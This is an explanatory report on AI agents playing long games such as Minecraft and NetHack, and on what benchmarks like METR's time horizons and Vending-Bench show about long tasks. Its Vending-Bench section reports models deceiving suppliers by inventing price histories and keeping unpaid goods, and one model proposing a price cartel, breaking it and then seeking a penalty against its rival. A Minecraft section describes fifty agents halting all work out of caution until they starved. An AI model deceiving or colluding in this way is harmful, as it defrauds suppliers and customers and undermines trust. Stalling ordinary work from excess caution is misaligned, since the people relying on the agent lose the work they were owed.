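Several explanations fit Astra's behaviour. It may have judged that it needed a large supply of food before going anywhere dangerous. It may have lost the details of its earlier route in a compaction, or known the route but had trouble following it from the screen. Its confusion between sugar cane and a creeper suggests that it had difficulty recognising what it saw. The Gemini agents didn't have this problem because Mineflayer gave them the name of every nearby block and creature. They also had teammates who could continue while one of them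 replaced its equipment. The two runs therefore don't show that Gemini 4 Argon recovers from losses better than GPT-6 Astra.

Vals AI said that Astra had got further in Minecraft than any other AI system. Tom's Hardware published this on September 16, one day after the Claude agent with 37 tools killed the dragon, so the claim can be true only of agents that play from the screen. The result is still notable because earlier agents trained on keyboard and mouse controls had struggled to mine a diamond once they had an iron pickaxe, while Astra reached the Nether and set up a farm there.

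### What a record of one run can establish

The server's log contains the moment when Bulicame freed the End, and DeepMind kept every program with its output and every chat message. None of the programs used a server command, and neither the Observer nor the researchers found any cheating in the logs they reviewed. These records show that general-purpose coding agents can finish Minecraft from a random starting point on Easy, without a route or a skill library written by people, which was an open question before the autumn of 2026.

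The record also shows how particular failures happened and what the agents did next, which a success rate would not show. For example, the lost eyes came back within minutes, while the trouble with the dragon lasted for hours. But a single run can't show how often the agents would succeed, and even several runs would leave a wide range of possible success rates. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this. They also report that the run was their first launch, which makes it less likely that they picked a lucky success out of many failures.

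Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams on Twitch, killed the dragon in Minecraft's Hardcore mode, where death ends the game. Briefly's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Finally Completes Hardcore Minecraft, But Some Aren't Happy* reports that this was its 87th run. Human players accompanied it, distracted it from danger and rescued it. A video of the last fight would leave out the 86 failed runs and much of the help.

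A single run also can't show which part of a system made the difference. The Gemini team won with shared notes, helper functions, four players and a strong model. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same agents play without the chat or the shared memory, or in which one agent plays alone. The rescue of the eyes shows that teammates were useful at that moment, but not that four agents finish sooner than one, particularly since four agents have four times as many chances to die.

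Faldor and colleagues list further limits. Mineflayer gave the agents information that no human player sees, and its add-on found their routes for them. On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The server restarted six times, each time from a save up to five minutes old. Because the model already had so much knowledge of Minecraft, the run tested whether it could turn that knowledge into working programs for more than a day, not how the agents would perform in an unfamiliar game.

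### Fifty agents in a shelter

The Gemini run seems to be the latest reported dragon kill by AI agents. In a much larger experiment with a different aim, researchers from Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and Olam Labs put 50 agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol into one Minecraft world and told them to build a thriving civilisation.

The agents organised themselves quickly under a leader called Ada and cleared the trees around the starting point in about 90 seconds. Zombies and skeletons attacked on the first night, and 22 agents died. HeadTopics' *Minecraft AI experiment shows risk aversion and starvation under Ada's leadership* notes that human players know they lose very little by dying that early. These agents, however, became more and more cautious. After the third night, Ada cancelled all unnecessary digging, building and expeditions and told everyone to wait in a closed, lit shelter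 until they had a short, productive job to do.

The fifty agents in the shelter went hungry. One killed a spider to get string for a fishing rod, then decided that the river 70 blocks away was too dangerous and gave the rod to another agent. Four of them spent eleven minutes agreeing on who should spread a handful of bone meal on the wheat, according to PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft*. When the experiment ended after three hours, the group was still in the shelter.

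The Gemini agents died about 22 times an hour, as many deaths as the fifty agents had in their whole first night, but kept going. The difference in instructions may explain much of this. The Gemini team's only criterion of success was killing the dragon, and an agent hiding in a shelter isn't meeting it. The instruction to "build a thriving civilisation" has no such criterion, and an agent could reasonably take it to mean that keeping everyone alive comes first.

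## Attempts to finish NetHack in 2026

The fifty agents in the shelter behaved as though death were permanent. Death is permanent in NetHack, but hiding doesn't help there either, because a hero who stays in a safe place eventually starves. Vladislav Kurenkov, who leads a research group at the Russian institute AIRI, says in Kommersant's *Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ* that hunger is the second most common cause of death among his group's NetHack bots, with over a thousand cases. Bots that starve make their fatal mistake several thousand turns earlier, when they neglect their food supply.

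To win NetHack, a player has to decide which risks are worth taking long before the consequences appear. In September 2026, a language-model agent did this well enough to win. In November, the software-testing company Antithesis described a system that finds a way to win most games within minutes, but it does this by trying many continuations of the same game, which an ordinary player can't do.

### A hand-built harness in January

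Kenny, a developer who had played NetHack on and off for years without winning, wondered whether language models could do better. *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?*, published on January 30, describes a new harness Kenny built on the idea that a model would win if given a perfect handcrafted interface and exactly the right context. Kenny tried different models and watched them struggle, and ended the post wondering whether Kenny or a language model would win first.

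Other groups' agents also fell far short of a win in results from 2026. Kurenkov told Kommersant that language models playing directly had reached 13% on a scale of progress and died on the first levels of the dungeon. AutoAscend, the bot that won the 2021 competition, scored about 8% and had never got halfway through the game in 109,000 attempts. In September, an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 17%, and in some games it went deeper than AutoAscend ever had. Kurenkov warns that these figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of dungeons and different numbers of games.

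Some models had trouble with much less than a full game. AI Digest describes a group of agents that tried various games, including Hack, NetHack's predecessor. GPT-5.1 spent four days on Hack's first level, systematically following the walls, and never found the stairs down. Following the walls was a sensible way to start, but the agent's mistake was to continue for days when it wasn't working.

### Astra's ascension

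GPT-6 Astra ascended on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt. As far as Kenny can determine, this is the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent. Astra played NetHack 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public server, as a dwarven Valkyrie called CodexDelver, and won after 37,140 game turns. The server's log file has a September 9 timestamp in its name. Such timestamps usually mark the start of a game, in which case this one took about twelve days.

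NetHack's rules allow few shortcuts, so the win is evidence of much of what the agent did. The way to the lowest level opens only after a ritual that requires a bell, a candelabrum and a book. To get the bell, the hero must reach experience level 14 and then complete a quest. A vampire called Vlad has the candelabrum, and the Wizard of Yendor has the book. The candelabrum needs seven candles, which players usually buy in a shop in the Gnomish Mines, roughly forty levels above where they must light them.

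After the ritual, the hero takes the Amulet from the high priest of Moloch. As the hero climbs back up, the Wizard repeatedly returns from the dead to steal it. The Astral Plane has three altars, and the hero can't tell from a distance which one belongs to the right god.

Astra must also have managed its food. A hero uses about one unit of nutrition per turn, and a food ration provides 800. Surviving for 37,140 turns therefore takes the equivalent of about 45 rations, unless the hero slows digestion with magic or prays when close to fainting. An agent that thought about food only when "Hungry" appeared would probably have run into trouble.

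The length of the game also gives a rough idea of how careful a player has to be. Suppose that the risk of dying is the same on every turn. For a hero to survive 37,140 turns half the time, that risk has to be

1 − 0.5^(1/37,140) ≈ 1 in 54,000.

The risk is concentrated in a few dangerous moments, and one win isn't enough to show how risky Astra's play was. But a reckless player would rarely win a game this long, and Astra also came close to winning on its first attempt.

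Astra's total number of turns is in the range that Küttler and colleagues give for expert wins, so it did not win by waiting around. A fast game leaves less time to starve or meet wandering monsters, but also less time to collect protection.

### A harness written by the player

Astra built its own harness. Kenny wrote none of the code and didn't read it either. Its design has four main parts, Kenny explains.

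The *observations* are the terminal screen with some structure added. NetHack's screen is already text, but a model may misread the grid of characters, for instance by miscounting the columns between the hero and a door. The added structure can spare the model some of the work of interpreting the grid. The structure doesn't reveal hidden things, as Mineflayer does in Minecraft, because the game runs on the server and Astra's computer receives only what a player would see.

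Astra could send several commands in one batch without what Kenny calls "blindly holding down a key". Suppose the hero sets off down a corridor twenty steps long and a soldier ant appears after the sixth. Soldier ants move one and a half times as fast as an ordinary hero and attack twice each time they act. If the harness sends all twenty steps regardless, the hero keeps walking for fourteen turns while the ant bites and stings. If it stops the batch when the ant appears, the model can decide whether to fight, retreat or use magic, and most of the corridor still takes only one decision.

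CodeHack's skills stop for the same reason, but researchers wrote those in advance. Astra had to identify when a long action becomes dangerous and write that check into its code. A program that checks for danger after every step does so as reliably on turn 30,000 as on turn 30, without relying on the model to keep checking.

Helper programs handled NetHack's many tedious tasks, such as walking back to a staircase across levels the hero had already cleared. Without them, a language model has to read the screen and decide again at every stage, which takes a lot of computation.

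For *memory*, Astra used files instead of one long conversation. A NetHack player needs to know many things that never appear on the screen, such as the turn on which the hero last prayed. Prayer can rescue a starving or badly wounded hero, but praying again too soon angers the god and may be fatal. A player who has written down the turn number can check it hundreds of turns later, even if the original conversation is no longer available.

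Kenny favored meticulously handcrafted harnesses in January, but by September favored leaving everything to the agent. The win proves that a hand-built harness isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that Astra's own harness was better than one a person could have made, because the model had also changed. Testing that would require giving Astra the January harness and seeing how far it got.

Hardfought, the public server, keeps its own record of each game, and a player can't copy a saved game or restore an earlier position without breaking into the server. The evidence for the ascension therefore doesn't depend on the agent's report or on Kenny's knowledge of the harness. This matters because nobody read the code, and a helper program could in principle cheat.

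### Playing with the source code open

Astra was allowed to look things up, including in NetHack's source code, which specifies exactly how prayer works, what each kind of corpse does to a hero who eats it, and which attacks each monster has. This access is a large advantage over a beginner, though Ryan and colleagues call reading the source "practically a rite of passage" among the game's enthusiasts.

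It doesn't contain the layout of the current dungeon or say what the pink potion does in this game. Astra still had to explore, identify its items safely and notice when a rule applied.

Kenny considers NetHack a good test because a model can explain resistances or a certain monster correctly and then fail to apply what it knows. GPT-4o had the same trouble with the stairs in BALROG, and source code would not have helped, because the model already knew the answer. Open reference material probably helped Astra most in rare situations, where misremembering a rule slightly can kill the hero, but access to it is not enough to explain how the agent kept applying thousands of ordinary rules for 37,140 turns.

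### What survives a dead hero

Nothing in the game passes from a dead hero to the next one, and the language model doesn't change between games. Astra could therefore carry lessons forward only in the code and files of the software around the model.

Such lessons are useful only if they are general. A note that a certain monster is too dangerous to fight at close range still applies after the character dies, and so does a better rule for stopping a batch of moves. The Gemini agents in Minecraft had an easier task because their chests, portals and notes about places stayed useful after a death.

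The series ended when Astra won, so the win would have come last even if every attempt had had the same chance of success. The order of the results, two failures and then a win, is therefore not evidence that the agent learned.

The first attempt is more informative. Astra got "pretty darn close" to winning before it had lost a game in the series, so it had most of the necessary ability from the start. The ascension is strong evidence that an agent can plan and stay careful within one long game, but much weaker evidence that it learns from its deaths. A better test of learning than the order of results is to find a danger that killed one hero and check whether a later hero handled it differently. Kenny has made all three runs available, so readers can check this themselves.

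### Searching many branches of one game

Antithesis also has a long history with NetHack. Its methods grew out of *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see what goes wrong. Ryan and colleagues recount that one founder wanted a general testing tool and another wanted "a fuzzer so smart it can beat NetHack", until they realised that these were the same project. Finding a serious fault, like reaching the Amulet of Yendor, may require a long and unlikely series of events.

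The search depends on making the game deterministic, so that the same starting state and the same key presses always lead to the same result. The software can then save the game, try one continuation, go back and try another. If the hero dies, the search abandons that branch and continues from an earlier state. At the end, it has a sequence of key presses that leads from the first turn to ascension.

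Searching across branches can also find lucky outcomes. On a fixed seed, waiting a turn before attacking may change which random numbers the game uses, so a blow that missed in one branch may hit in another. A person playing an ordinary game can't go back and retry after a miss.

A simple example shows how much this helps. Suppose that a game contains 20 dangerous moments and the hero has a 50% chance of surviving each. In a single game, the chance of surviving them all is

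0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000.

Suppose the hero must survive 20 dangerous moments to finish the game, with a 50% chance of surviving each. A player who starts again after every death would need about a million games on average. A search that saves the game after each success would need an average of 40 tries, or two per moment. The hero fights equally well in both cases, but the search needs fewer tries because each death loses only the progress made since the last save.

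NetHack is harder than this example because a hero may survive a danger and still be in a hopeless position. For instance, a hero may reach Medusa's island alive but with nothing to block her gaze, and retrying the last few turns won't provide protection such as a mirror. The search therefore has to keep other branches open and judge which are promising. It can't try everything, because the 93 actions that Küttler and colleagues count allow 93¹⁰ sequences of ten key presses, or about 48 billion billion.

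Fuzzers often measure progress by *code coverage*, the share of the program's code that has run so far. This encourages variety, but a hero can trigger many parts of NetHack's code without getting closer to the Amulet. Ryan and colleagues write that they learned from the game that coverage is valuable but not enough, and that a system also needs some reward for curiosity.

Antithesis ran into a similar problem with Tetris. In *My quest to see all of Tetris*, Grieser (2026) writes that the company named a conference room after the game in 2021 because it considered Tetris beaten. Teenage players later reached parts of the game that its software had never reached. Grieser then tried to get to the point where the level counter rolls over from 255 to 0. This took several rounds, including one where progress stopped at level 160, and a new objective function, the formula that scores positions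 for the search. NetHack has an agreed ending, so what counts as beating it is less open to dispute.

### What the AI agents contributed

The latest version of Antithesis's system, which AI agents use as a tool, takes a partial description of a task and fills in the rest through search and optimisation. A description might require the hero to gain experience before starting the quest and to collect the bell before attempting the ritual. The search then looks for key presses that achieve this.

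Ryan and colleagues say that capable agents with this tool can beat NetHack in 30 seconds. A language model can answer only a few requests in that time, so the search must choose most of the thousands of moves. CodeHack's skills also spared the model from choosing individual key presses, but if a skill led the hero into a fatal fight, the game was over. With this tool, the software can return to a point before the fight and continue from there.

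Antithesis reports that its system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. The median time is under two minutes, but this counts only the seeds where the system succeeds. The median over all seeds would be longer, at about the 63rd percentile of the successful times. These are wall-clock times, so they don't reflect how many computers were running at once. Antithesis is also describing its own product, which gives it an incentive to choose the most flattering measure.

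Still, succeeding on 80% of seeds within five minutes is remarkable for a game that few people ever win. The remaining seeds are probably winnable too, since human experts have won dozens of games in a row, which would be very unlikely if one dungeon in five were impossible. The search probably needs more time on some seeds or has trouble with certain situations.

The value of this result as evidence about planning depends on where the plan came from. The agents and engineers supplied at least part of the order of tasks, and the search worked out how to do them in a particular dungeon. Caution matters little, because a death wastes only the time the search spent on that branch. The system learns from death in the narrow sense that each one rules out a continuation. But the winning key presses work for one seed and would soon kill a hero in another dungeon. Anything more widely useful has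 to be in the task description or in the way the search chooses its branches.

Kurenkov told Kommersant that people should look less at whether a system wins NetHack than at how it wins. He said Deep Blue's chess victory revealed little about machine intelligence because brute-force search proved sufficient, while the lasting result in Go was the method of learning by self-play. His group is betting that a model that can't play NetHack can still write a program that does. He added that this hasn't worked for anyone yet and that no system has got past 20% of the game. Astra's ascension contradicts the second statement. It also gives the bet some support, since Astra wrote much of what it needed as code, though it still made decisions itself when the code stopped.

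### Lucky seeds and easy characters

Ryan and colleagues call earlier wins, including those by Astra and the hand-written bots, "skin-of-their-teeth affairs" that depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. They say nobody else has a system that wins quickly and reliably with any character.

The criticism of the role is fair, because a Valkyrie fights well from the start, resists cold and moves quietly. Being a dwarf also makes most inhabitants of the Gnomish Mines peaceful, and many other low-level characters die there. But an easy role is far from enough to win. Few of AutoAscend's Valkyries even reached dungeon level 10.

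Luck is harder to assess. A player can get a favourable dungeon by starting many games and giving up on the bad ones, but Kenny made only three attempts, which left little opportunity for this. However, other people may have tried to finish NetHack with various models and never reported their failures. If so, the first public success is more likely to have been lucky than it would seem from Kenny's three games alone.

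Ryan and colleagues' own claim covers far more kinds of character. They devote the last part of their account to a "chaotic vegan nudist monk", who eats no animal products and wears no armour, restrictions that experienced players adopt to make the game harder. An easy role can't explain a win with such a character, but luck still could, because the system searches for lucky branches and keeps them.

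Neither project has met the standard that Küttler and colleagues set for solving NetHack. Astra would have to ascend ten times in a row with characters it didn't choose. Antithesis's search would have to do the same without going back to an earlier point in the game.

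## Why benchmarks and complete games disagree, and what either shows beyond games

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.96% on NetHack in BALROG, and GPT-6 Astra won the game in a different harness, so the two results don't measure the same thing. At least seven factors may explain the difference, and experiments have isolated only some of them.

### Possible causes

Newer models are the obvious possible explanation. Cupiał and colleagues isolated the model's effect by keeping the harness fixed, and GPT-5 achieved more than twice the average progression of the fourteen models they tested. But GPT-5 was the strongest of them, so nobody has tested whether a better model alone would be enough to win. One way to test this would be to run Astra in the harness that Kenny built in January, where the models of the time struggled.

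Astra was also allowed to write its own tools. The CodeHack experiments isolated the effect of having skills, which was large, but people had written those skills in advance. An agent that writes its own can fill a gap when it finds one, such as the missing routine for dropping gold. It can also write a faulty program and keep using it for thousands of turns. Until somebody runs Astra without this permission, we can only guess how much it contributed to the win.

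Memory has better experimental support. Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize changed how the harness carried information forward, although that change had two parts. But those games are short, and in Epoch AI's longer board game, earlier compaction helped one model and hurt another. The size of the effect in a NetHack game of 37,140 turns is therefore unknown.

A step limit affects only agents that survive long enough to reach it. A 10,000-turn limit would have prevented Astra from winning, however well it played, but NetPlay's games lasted only about 1,300 turns on average. More time would also hardly have helped an agent stuck behind a shopkeeper. No experiment has varied the limit in NetHack while keeping everything else the same.

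Another limit is the number of tries an agent gets. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues) tests how fast agents can finish ten games. In one setting, the agent submits a complete list of button presses, learns when the character reached the goal, and edits the list. It normally gets one try per turn. Allowing up to 200 improved results so much that the number of tries mattered more than the choice of model. This helps explain Antithesis's success with search, but not Astra's, because Astra couldn't replay a fight.

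TextQuests isolated the effect of reference material in text adventures, where hint booklets nearly doubled GPT-5's progress. Any effect of NetHack's source code on Astra is conjecture.

Easier settings clearly matter in some cases. AutoAscend did much better with Valkyries than with the average character, but nobody has tested how much Astra's role helped it. In Minecraft, the Gemini team played on Easy, and its programs could detect blocks hidden behind rock. *EviCraft* (2026) describes software that could isolate the effect of this extra information. In one setting, the agent's programs can look up only what its character has perceived, while in another they can look up the blocks for at least 64 blocks around. All other rules stay the same, so the difference between an agent's scores in the two settings would measure how much the extra information helps.

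The last possible cause is that people report their successes and keep quiet about their failures. Suppose that fifty people each gave an agent one try at NetHack, with a 2% chance of winning. The chance that at least one of them had a win to report would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Nobody knows how many attempts went unreported, so this too is a conjecture, and two facts count against it. Astra nearly won its first game for Kenny, which would be surprising for an agent with a 2% chance, and the Gemini team won on its first launch.

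To settle much of this, researchers could have an older and a newer model each play in BALROG's standard loop and in a harness the model wrote itself. If Astra scored in single digits in the standard loop, the harness would explain most of the disagreement. The model probably explains a good part of it, though, since agents with skills and notes had been playing NetHack for years without winning. Even with this experiment, the two causes may be hard to separate, because a weaker model may write a bad harness.

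### What one win in three attempts establishes

Suppose that each of Kenny's three attempts had the same chance *p* of success. The usual 95% interval for *p* starts where one or more wins would have a probability of only 2.5%, and ends where one win or none would:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.8%  
(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 0.025, so p ≈ 91%

This calculation assumes that Kenny had decided on three attempts beforehand. If the plan was to stop at the first win, the upper end should be the value of *p* at which two losses in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

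(1 − p)² = 0.025, so p ≈ 84%

Both intervals are consistent with an agent that wins most of its games and with one that wins once in a hundred. The Gemini team's one win in one launch is even less informative, with an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

Small benchmarks have the opposite problem. A model typically gets five runs of NetHack on BALROG, and five losses rule out only win rates above about 52%, because 0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025. If exactly one of these eight games was going to be a win anyway, there was a 3/8 chance that it would be one of Kenny's three. The number of wins therefore barely distinguishes Astra from the agents with single-digit scores. How the agents lost is better evidence, since Astra came close to winning its first game, while GPT-5 with skills reached level 8 in only a quarter of its games.

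To estimate a win rate of about one in three to within ten percentage points, Kenny would need roughly

1.96² × (1/3) × (2/3) / 0.1² ≈ 85 games.

At about twelve days each, they would take nearly three years one after another, though they could run side by side.

All of these formulas assume that the attempts are independent, and Kenny's probably weren't, because Astra could carry programs and notes from one hero to the next. If its chances of winning the three games were 10%, 30% and 60%, for example, there would be no single success rate to estimate. Somebody who took over the finished programs and notes could expect to win about 60% of the time, and somebody who started Astra from nothing about 10%.

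Shared tools can also make the results more alike. If a helper program fails to notice a certain monster, that monster may kill every hero. When any two attempts have a correlation of *r*, *n* attempts carry about as much information about the average success rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, Kenny's three attempts would count as one and a half.

### Recalling a game and learning it

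People have written so much about Minecraft and NetHack that a model can recite most of a winning plan before its first move. A win therefore can't show how much the agent learned while playing, so researchers have changed the rules or used games that few people have written about.

*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) uses the first approach. Its test changes the materials needed for some items, the action that produces them, or both, and alters more items at each of three levels. An agent that trusts the recipe from its training data will keep trying and failing to craft the item, while one that learns from experience will eventually drop the recipe. Changing materials and actions separately can also show whether a wrong ingredient or a wrong action is harder to unlearn.

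Knowledge of the wrong version can cause the same trouble without any deliberate change. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Pokémon, expected to need tea where the game required soda, because it had mixed up two versions.

Fujinuma and colleagues also compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar but much less famous free game. Eleven models started from a slow route to the first gym, where the player earns a badge, and had 200 turns to improve it. The best model made the Pokémon route 24.4% faster, but the best improvement in Tuxemon was 5.9%. Four models never produced an edited Tuxemon route that reached the gym.

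Fujinuma and colleagues infer that the models had read about Pokémon. That is plausible, but the starting routes weren't equally easy to improve. The Pokémon route came from a game in which Claude Opus 5's team was knocked out twice, and Kimi K3 made the largest improvement, much of it by avoiding one of those defeats. The Tuxemon route came from a script. It is harder to explain by the starting routes why the models ranked differently in the two games, since Kimi K3 didn't improve the Tuxemon route, while Inkling-Small came last in Pokémon and third in Tuxemon. Some of the change in ranking may be luck, because each model appears to have had only one run.

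Another comparison in *SPEEDRUNBENCH* shows how an existing plan can hold an agent back. On a level of SuperTux, a free platform game, all eleven agents started with a working route that took 9,498 frames (images of the game), and none got it below 8,412. When the same agents had to find their own route, three failed, but the slowest route among the other eight took only 2,405 frames. When given a route, the agents refined it instead of looking for a better one. The Gemini team similarly spent hours refining its attacks on a dragon that kept healing.

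ARC-AGI-3 remains the best evidence of learning during play, since its games come without instructions and Astra solved nearly all of them. ARC Prize describes how the model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. In the much longer Earthborne Rangers, the best model gained only five objectives out of 21 from practice. So the evidence for learning is strong in short games but modest in longer ones. NetHack would suit a harder test because anyone may change its code. Researchers could change which corpses are poisonous and what prayer does, withhold the new source code, and measure how long an agent takes to notice.

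### From Minecraft to software work

Faldor and colleagues argue that complex software engineering and enterprise work demand the same long-horizon coding and coordination as their run. They have more than an analogy to support this, because their players were copies of a general-purpose coding agent, with the same shell, version control and file editing that it uses for software work. Much of what the players did well is ordinary programming practice, such as reading an error message, saving the fix as a function and telling the other players about the bug.

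The games still differ from most work in ways that favour the agent. In Minecraft, the team could die 605 times and carry on, but a company can't keep losing its customers' records. The rules never changed, so a fix that worked once kept working. The goal fit in one sentence, and the server's log could show that the agents had met it. Monsters attacked the agents but didn't adapt their tactics to the agents' habits. NetHack removes only the first advantage, because death there is final.

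Tests of ordinary software work often share these features. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list, drawn up by the evaluation organisation METR, of ways its own tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish a mistake. METR's measurements are still the most useful comparison with the games, because they measure how long a task an agent can do.

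### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an agent's results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, so the Gemini team's 27 hours of play don't amount to a 27-hour horizon.

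Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's success at Minecraft, which people take a median of 45 hours to finish, is therefore poor evidence of how it would do on any particular 45-hour project.

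Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At the start of the year, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them. By May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published its update, with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can do doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would grow about tenfold in a year.

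Models did worse when success was a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

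In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. This is evidence against using a horizon, or a game result, to forecast performance on office work, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. Winning Minecraft or NetHack is much more like METR's checkable tasks than like designing a useful evaluation, so wins are better evidence of how agents will do on long programming projects with clear tests than on work whose goal is in dispute.

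### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, resembles running a business more closely than a dragon hunt does. Starting with $500, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to end with the largest possible bank balance. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers complaints. Suppliers may go out of business or try to overcharge it, and deliveries may arrive late. A conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026) lists about 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide.

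GPT-6 Astra leads the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported earlier in the year that Claude Opus 4.6 had ended with just over $8,000. The task was the same for both models, so the difference supports the view that newer models are better at staying on course through a long task.

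Andon Labs also runs an arena, where several models have vending machines at the same location. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both the Vending-Bench and arena results for three models.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance against the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

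All three models earned less with rivals than alone, but this doesn't show that they planned badly, because three machines in one place have to share customers. GPT-6 Sol had done best alone and won three of the four games, so in this case the solo test predicted the winner.

All three models also deceived their suppliers. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. The benchmark counts only money, and the game ends after a year. A real supplier could sue or warn others, so a tactic that raises the score might ruin an actual business.

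### Opponents who adapt

Sustained play in Minecraft or NetHack is weak evidence that an agent can plan against people. It does show that the agent can keep pursuing a distant goal, manage supplies and recover from setbacks, all of which a strategist needs to do. But NetHack monsters follow fixed rules, whereas a person who has fallen for a trick once will probably watch for it next time, so a good plan against people has to account for how they will respond.

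An earlier round of the arena shows how much the response matters. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no one sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost $1.50. According to Inc. Russia, the others agreed, and Sol immediately dropped its price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and demanded a penalty for Opus, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

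Whether undercutting is profitable for Sol depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, three sellers with equal prices share the sales, and a cheaper seller gets them all. Keeping the agreement earns Sol 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day. Undercutting earns 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 on the first day, a gain of $12.70. If the rivals then only match the price, Sol earns $6.40 a day and takes 127 days to lose what it gained. If they start a price war that brings the price down to $1.60, Sol earns $1 a day and loses the gain by the third day.

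These models bargain, bluff and retaliate, which neither Minecraft nor NetHack required. But their opponents were other models, and all of them knew they were in a simulation. The researchers consider these episodes anecdotes, too few to compare the models firmly.

Agents did worse in tests with real people, at least when they ran on older models. Staff at the AI company Anthropic talked an agent called Claudius into steep discounts at an office vending machine, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Futurism reports that an agent at the *Wall Street Journal* with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. The people in these offices could try one story after another until something worked, and no simulated customer had been that inventive. Models have improved so much since then that these failures are weak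 evidence of how Astra would do in the same job.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a newer test with current models and real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help, and all fifteen lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to twelve sales, eleven by Claude's businesses. Astra made no sales but came first because it spent so little, with an average loss of $89. The NetHack bots that stayed on the upper levels did well in their competition for much the same reason. Seventy-seven hours is also very little time for a new shop to find customers, let alone for competitors to notice it and respond.
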